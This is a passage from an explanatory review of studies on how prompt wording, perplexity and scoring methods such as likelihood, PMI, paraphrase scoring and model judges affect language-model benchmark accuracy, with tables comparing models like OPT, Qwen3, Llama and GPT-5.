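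Common words didn't reliably help either. The larger instruction-tuned OPT scored 88.8% on IMDB with prompts that used the word "review" but 93.1% with "commentary", even though it was trained on many instructions containing "review". Leidinger and colleagues concluded that whether low or high perplexity works better depends on the model and dataset.

This conflicts more with the 2022 paper's general claim than with its data. IMDB is the only dataset the two studies share, and Gonen and colleagues didn't find the predicted pattern there either. Their strongest results came from sorting texts by topic and predicting single words, neither of which Leidinger and colleagues tested.

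### Rewording single requests

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) asked whether perplexity can identify the better wording of a single request. This matters in practice because people who use chatbots send one request at a time, with no dataset to average over. Cao and colleagues took varied user requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected these by hand. A GPT-4 judge then compared each model's answer with one from GPT-4. Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate averaged 54.9% with the best wording of each request and 9.4% with the worst.

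Cao and colleagues computed a separate correlation between perplexity and answer quality for each request. For the Llama chat models, about 45% of cases showed a weak correlation or none (between −0.3 and 0.3), and positive and negative correlations were almost equally common. They also tried Min-K% Prob, a method Zettlemoyer co-developed for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. It uses only the least probable tokens, and it predicted quality no better than perplexity did.

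The 45% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because each correlation is based on only eleven wordings. Under standard statistical assumptions, two unrelated quantities measured on so few wordings would show a weak correlation only about 63% of the time, and a moderate or strong one the rest of the time by chance. The even split between positive and negative correlations is more informative, because negative correlations should have clearly outnumbered positive ones if low perplexity generally helped.

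But Cao and colleagues reworded the whole request, including the problem to be solved, and scored individual answers, whereas the 2022 study by Gonen and colleagues reworded only the instruction and averaged over 1,000 inputs. A modest average advantage could exist and still be useless for picking the best wording of one request.

### Perplexity of the problem itself

Several newer studies measured the perplexity of the question instead of the instruction. They are often cited alongside the 2022 paper, but their results concern which problems are hard for a model, and a problem can be both unusual and difficult.

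Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, gave ten open models short logic puzzles. In one, either Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book, and Jane is not watching anything. The models had to judge whether it follows that John is reading. Lower perplexity went with better performance in every model, but the correlation was only −0.09, so perplexity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance. The logical form of the puzzle also mattered. When Wang and Shi replaced the content with invented words, perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but performance did not fall for many puzzle types.

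Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*, found a somewhat stronger link in mathematics. Across six Qwen and Llama models, the correlation between a problem's perplexity and the share of 16 attempts that a model got right ranged from −0.17 to −0.23. That was enough for ordering problems for training, as they intended, but they compared different problems rather than different wordings of the same problem. The high-perplexity problems also contained more non-English characters.

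A rewording experiment in *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) avoids that difficulty. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each school mathematics problem twice, once in more common words and once in rarer ones. The researchers kept only the 738 pairs for which three annotators agreed that both versions meant the same as the original.

| Model | Rarer words (%) | Commoner words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7 | 68.7 |
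| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5 | 88.8 |

The gain of about 8 points is better evidence of cause than any of the correlations, because the underlying problem stays the same. On commonsense questions, the gain was about 2 points. But Lu and colleagues measured word frequency, not perplexity, and they didn't vary the instruction. Their rarer versions were also about two school grades harder to read on a standard readability formula, so frequency wasn't the only thing that changed. Since they compared common words with deliberately rare ones, the 8-point gain doesn't measure how much simpler wording would help on an ordinary problem.

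The newest model in these perplexity tests is Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, so these results don't show whether the weak relationship holds for the much larger systems of late 2026.

### Why the studies disagree

One possible reason is that the studies used different models, and models differ in which prompts work well for them. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 prompts on six models, including Llama 4 Scout, Gemma3 and Qwen3. For most pairs of models, a prompt's performance on one was only weakly related to its performance on the other.

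Perplexity seems to capture little of this difference. In the 2022 classification tasks, OPT 175B and Bloom shared an average of 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones.

Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because two models appear in both main studies. For OPT 30B on IMDB, the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy was 0.22 in Gonen's data and −0.37 in Leidinger's. The model and dataset were the same, so the reversal must come from the prompts or other details of the setup, such as the answer labels.

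The small number of wordings per request probably explains some of the scatter in Cao's results, but it doesn't explain Leidinger's, which used an average of about 180 prompts per task. Instruction tuning might also weaken the link, since it teaches a model to respond to instructions that were rare in its original training text. This is conjecture, and it can't be the full explanation, because the correlations for Leidinger's three base models also had mixed signs.

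The kind of rewording may matter more. Gonen's paraphrases often changed what the prompt asked for, from what an article is "about" to which "label" fits it best, while Leidinger's edits mostly changed the grammar and kept the question the same. If low perplexity is partly a sign that a question suits its task, it should predict accuracy across Gonen's paraphrases but not across Leidinger's edits. Nobody in these studies tested this, but running Leidinger's grammatical edits on AG News, where the original correlation was strongest, would be a simple first test.

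## 2023 to 2026: Is the fragility in the model or in the scoring?

Holtzman and colleagues did not measure surface form competition directly. They inferred it from the accuracy gained with PMI_DC, and those gains could have had other causes. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI calculated an upper limit on the competition's effect. The models they tested are now obsolete, but their method works for any model whose probabilities researchers can access.

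### An upper limit on the competition

For each listed option, consider every string that means the same thing, including the option itself. Wiegreffe and colleagues defined surface form competition (SFC) as the probability of all those strings minus the probability of the listed one, added up over the options:

SFC = Σ [ P(all phrasings of option i | question) − P(option i | question) ]

Nobody can list every phrasing, so nobody can compute this directly. A researcher can compute PMA, the total probability on the listed options. Whatever the synonyms took must come out of the remainder, so

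0 ≤ SFC ≤ 1 − PMA

For a single question, competition can't change the answer when the remainder, 1 − PMA, is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. PMA is 0.90, so all other strings share 0.10. Even if every one of them meant "puddle", that option would rise only to 0.45, still below 0.55.

This test can rule out competition but can't show that it occurred, because the remaining probability may be on irrelevant strings. It also rules out very little when the prompt doesn't list the answer options, as in the 2021 experiments. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, PMA was barely above zero when the prompt contained only the question, so nearly all the probability was on strings other than the answer options.

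### Listing the options

Wiegreffe and colleagues then tried to reduce the competition by putting the options in the prompt. PMA rose for all six models and came close to 100% with lettered options and one solved example, but accuracy did not consistently rise with it. GPT-3 Curie and OPT 30B, both base models, were most accurate when the options were left out, where PMA was lowest. Accuracy hardly changed for the larger GPT-3 Davinci and its instruction-tuned version. Only FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, the two strongest models, were clearly more accurate with the options included.

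On MMLU, showing the models the options without the question raised average PMA from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised PMA by only about 3 more points but raised accuracy by about 12. A model can get the permitted strings from the list of options, but it needs the question to choose among them.

When the prompt listed the answer options and included two solved examples, surface form competition could have changed instruction-tuned models' predictions on at most 5% of questions. Competition between synonyms can therefore explain few of the errors in this prompt format, which is close to how people now usually test such models.

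Low PMA can also indicate a failure unrelated to synonyms. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models prompts that each quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right. The permitted replies were five numbers from 10 to 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but likelihood scoring still produced a forecast from them.

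Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted a reader's success no better than chance (0.49 on a ranking measure where chance is 0.5). The scores had come from the wrong point in the reply, and when Guo and colleagues began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the figure rose to 0.62.

### Where PMI_DC stopped helping

A scoring method free of surface form competition would add up the probabilities of all the phrasings of each option and pick the option with the largest total. PMI_DC instead ranks options roughly by how probable the question is given each answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw no general reason for the two rankings to agree, and they pointed out that PMI_DC introduces competition among questions. For instance, "water" answers many science questions, so any particular one is improbable given "water", and PMI_DC penalizes the answer as a result.

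In their experiments, PMI_DC always improved accuracy when the prompt omitted the answer options, as in 2021. When the prompt listed the options, PMI_DC generally lowered accuracy for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. They recommended omitting the options and using a PMI-type score for base models, and listing lettered options and scoring by plain probability for instruction-tuned ones.

The advice for base models may also be out of date. Qian and colleagues measured how clearly each scoring choice separates the best model from chance, relative to the noise in its scores, using models partway through training. They compared pairs of test setups that differed in one choice. PMI did better in 66% of these comparisons for 26 models with 2 billion parameters, but in only 17% for three models with 7 to 9 billion. Even for the small models, it did better in just 18% when the criterion was whether scores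 rise steadily during training.

Qian and colleagues called the differences between scales suggestive because they had only three larger models. Parameter count probably doesn't fully explain the differences, since PMI_DC had the best accuracy on most datasets with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The larger models in the 2026 study had also trained on trillions of tokens, compared with 100 billion for the small ones.

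In one of their examples, two plausible test setups ranked the same six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. A developer using such a test to choose training data could pick the best dataset under one setup and the worst under the other.

### Models trained on the same content

When researchers test existing models, they don't know what score a model should get for what it knows. To address this, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), working mainly at Meta, trained models that should have the same knowledge for *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* They used a language model to translate a large English text collection into Spanish, then trained English and Spanish models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They gave each language its own tokenizer so that neither needed more tokens for the same text. If a test measured only knowledge, an English model should score about the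 same on the English test as its Spanish counterpart does on the translated test.

They did not. These are the English model's leads on ARC-Easy at 1 billion parameters, in percentage points:

| Prompt | Scoring | English lead |
|---|---|---|
| English template for both models, no solved examples | Raw likelihood | 5.3 |
| English template for both models, no solved examples | PMI | 4.4 |
| Each model's own language, no solved examples | Raw likelihood | 4.0 |
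| Each model's own language, five solved examples | Raw likelihood | 1.8 |
| Each model's own language, five solved examples | Best paraphrase | −0.3 |

Much of the false gap came from the prompt. Replacing "Question" and "Answer" with their Spanish equivalents and adding solved examples removed 3.5 of the 5.3 points before any changes to the answers. PMI narrowed the gap by less than a point and cut the English model's accuracy from 71.6% to 61.2%. Length normalization widened the gap.

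The last row uses Janeiro and colleagues' ParaEval method. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote roughly five alternative phrasings of every answer option, right or wrong. ParaEval scores each phrasing by likelihood and gives the option the highest score. With five solved examples in the prompt, this cut the gap from 2.30 points to 0.28, averaged over three training runs. PMI's 4.4 was measured without examples, so the two results don't show how much better ParaEval is than PMI.

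In a second comparison, without the change of language, Janeiro and colleagues trained another English model on text that had been translated into Spanish and back, which kept most of the content but changed the wording. On the original English tests, the standard model scored 2.3 points higher than this model on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag. With ParaEval, the standard model scored 0.1 points higher on ARC-Easy and 1.3 points lower on HellaSwag. Translation can lose information, so the two models' knowledge may not have been identical, but this is still the best evidence so far that familiarity with an answer's wording affects likelihood scores.

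ParaEval could still tell a larger model from a smaller one, so it didn't close gaps simply by making the test insensitive. On the harder ARC questions, the 8-billion-parameter English model led the 3-billion one by 7.5 points with the original wording and 8.4 with paraphrases. But the result depends on which model writes the paraphrases. At 8 billion parameters, paraphrases by Claude cut the English–Spanish gap on HellaSwag from 1.6 points to 0.5, while those by Gemini cut it only to 1.5.

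Janeiro and colleagues also tried ParaEval on four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, and it narrowed the English–Spanish gaps by 14% to 32%. Nobody controlled what those models had learned, so the remaining gaps may reflect real differences in knowledge.

### Wording that flatters a model

Taking the best phrasing is not the same as adding up all of them, which is what the 2023 definition calls for. Janeiro and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to know whether a model knows a fact in any wording. They also tested a sum over the same phrasings, which comes closer to a competition-free prediction. These are the English models' accuracies in percent:

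| Test and model size | Original wording | Best phrasing | Sum of phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 1B | 72.3 | 70.5 | 71.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, 3B | 46.9 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 54.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HellaSwag, 1B | 44.4 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| HellaSwag, 8B | 54.6 | 51.6 | 51.5 |

If surface form competition mainly made models look less capable than they are, adding up the probabilities of the phrasings should have raised accuracy. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points on ARC-Challenge but fell by about 1 point on ARC-Easy and 3 on HellaSwag. This is a rough test, because six phrasings are a small sample of the possible ones, but it is evidence against the idea that scoring a single string always underestimates a model.

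Accuracy fell because some wrong options had been worded so badly that a model could easily reject them. One ARC-Easy question has the wrong option "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations". When this was rephrased as "Genes can skip generations", it scored higher than the correct answer. In another question, the model chose the correct answer, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", only after it was rephrased as "Streak test". In one English run on ARC-Easy, 102 answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong.

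Accuracy looks much better when only the correct answer is paraphrased. For the English models, it rose from 72.3% to 79.9% on ARC-Easy at 1 billion parameters and from 54.4% to 68.2% on ARC-Challenge at 8 billion. (The paper's introduction gives a smaller range, 5 to 8 points.) But this method gives the correct answer about six chances to score well and each wrong answer only one, so accuracy would probably rise even if the model had no additional knowledge. Janeiro and colleagues treat such figures as an upper bound.

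### Written answers and a model as judge

Everything above concerns likelihood scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues asked whether prompt sensitivity persists when a model writes its answer and another model grades it. They tested seven instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1-mini, with twelve prompt templates per task. The templates changed the instructions and the answer format but kept the question the same.

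With likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged written answers instead, Gemma 2's mean accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a point. The ranking of the four open models also varied less between templates. The average rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

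Hua and colleagues concluded that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of likelihood scoring and rigid answer matching, which miss correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Gemma's lowest score, 25%, suggests a more specific problem. Random guessing would give the same accuracy with four options, but changing the template would not remove the science knowledge that lets the model score 90%. The scored tokens may not have been where its answer would have appeared, as in the failure Guo and colleagues found.

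Grading can also be stable without a language model as judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues compared the judge with a rule-based checker that simplifies formulas before comparing them. The rank correlation was 0.96 with either method.

All seven models were instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't settle whether scoring caused the 30-point differences between prompts that Gonen and colleagues found in base models.

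### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reported much more fragility. It applied fifteen kinds of changes, meant to preserve each question's meaning, to six multiple-choice tests. The changes included typos, split words, rows of quotation marks around the text, added personas, and paraphrases by GPT-4o. The abstract of the March 2026 version reports performance drops of up to 12%, and an October revision raised that figure to about 21%. Among six open models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, although many of the shifts were small. For paraphrases without solved examples, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.84 to 0.89, about what two swaps of neighboring models would produce.

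The two versions allow a useful comparison because they scored the open models differently. The first used likelihood, while the revision had models write an answer letter in a marked field. Averaged over the six word-level changes, without solved examples, accuracy fell by these amounts in percentage points:

| Model | Likelihood scoring | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 2.7 |
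| Qwen3-32B | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Accuracy fell slightly more with written answers than with likelihood scoring for all six models. If likelihood scoring had caused this fragility, it should have fallen less. Most of the models also had higher baseline accuracy with written answers, and the falls were about the same share of the baseline under both methods for four of the six.

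The largest drops may still be partly an artifact of the scoring. Putting quotation marks around the text lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, and from 33.1% to 10.7% when the prompt included solved examples. Random guessing would give roughly 20% to 25% on these tests, so 10.7% suggests that many replies had no readable letter in the required field. A judge might have recovered some of those answers.

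Unreadable replies are less likely to explain the effect of typos on stronger models. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, although the default setting was severe, with a 50% chance of altering each word. Step-by-step reasoning only reduced Claude's average drop across three word-level changes from 2.79 points to 2.38. Both models date from 2025, so these figures don't measure how much fragility remains in the strongest systems of late 2026.

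### How far the two studies conflict

Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around a question, while Romanou and colleagues mostly changed or damaged the question itself. Their tests are most similar in paraphrasing, where the results mostly agree. In the revised Brittlebench results without solved examples, paraphrases changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than half a point, lowered the Qwen3 models' scores by at most 1.2 points, and raised the scores of two of the Llama models.

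GPT-5 is the exception, losing 4.6 to 5.7 points. But it also lost about 4 points when the prompt included a persona or an emotional phrase, and 3.7 when the prompt had extra spaces around punctuation. These changes are unrelated, so the similar losses could come from something else the runs had in common. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may also have made it less robust.

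The evidence supports Hua and colleagues on average accuracy under paraphrased instructions, but not a general claim that prompt sensitivity is an artifact of scoring. A tolerant judge can also hide a real failure. On HumanEval, a programming test, splitting words in the prompt led models to copy the stray spaces into their code. A reader can see the intended logic in a fragment such as "return numbe r", but the program won't run.

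A model's average score can also stay stable across templates while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions from each test, with one model answering each question under all twelve templates. The grade was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. On the other 48%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, though these gains and losses could cancel out in the average.

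Romanou and colleagues put a number on this by splitting the variation in correctness into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between versions of the same question

The second part made up about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. For a model with 77% accuracy, the total is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.18. If the second part is a quarter of that, two randomly chosen versions of a question would get different grades about 9% of the time. Some of those differences may come from random variation between runs, because the researchers ran each version only once.
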